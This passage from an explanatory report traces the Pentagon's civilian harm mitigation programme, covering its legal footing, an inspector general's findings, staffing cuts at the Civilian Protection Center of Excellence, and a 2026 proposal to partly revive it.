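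The instruction also says its requirements are not meant to reflect treaty or customary law. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that systematic efforts to reduce harm are part of a legal duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. If that is right, a government can't treat such efforts as optional. In the Pentagon's view, they are largely policy, which a new defense secretary can change.

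The Army's school held its first course in autumn 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias. But the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The objective on misidentification and bias was partly complete in February 2025 but later "at risk" because the Army had stopped paying for red team instructors.

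The inspector general also doubted that the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words people use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff disputed this.

As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced whether he accepted proposals to shrink or abolish the programme, but its steering committee had not met since December 2024 and its staff had been leaving. Defense One reports that the programme had a little under 200 people before the cuts and about two dozen by the start of the Iran war. Central Command, which ran that war, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists and was left with one. In some cases these specialists had acted as a red team and argued against strikes.

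The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and studied past mistakes, went from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. Current and former officials told Allam that, over the same period, the administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. Those changes increased the number of strikes that needed questioning while the Center was losing staff.

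Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the Center, although the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the Center. The 2023 instruction remained in force during a review due by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) notes that the Pentagon still reports civilian casualties to Congress, most recently on 10 August. When the inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, saw no need for one, partly because the Center still had full-time staff.

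In April 2026, however, Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported this, and by August a partial revival looked possible. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September a multinational group on protecting civilians, which the United States had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation. According to Defense One, Colby's memo justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay compensation, all of which happen after a strike.
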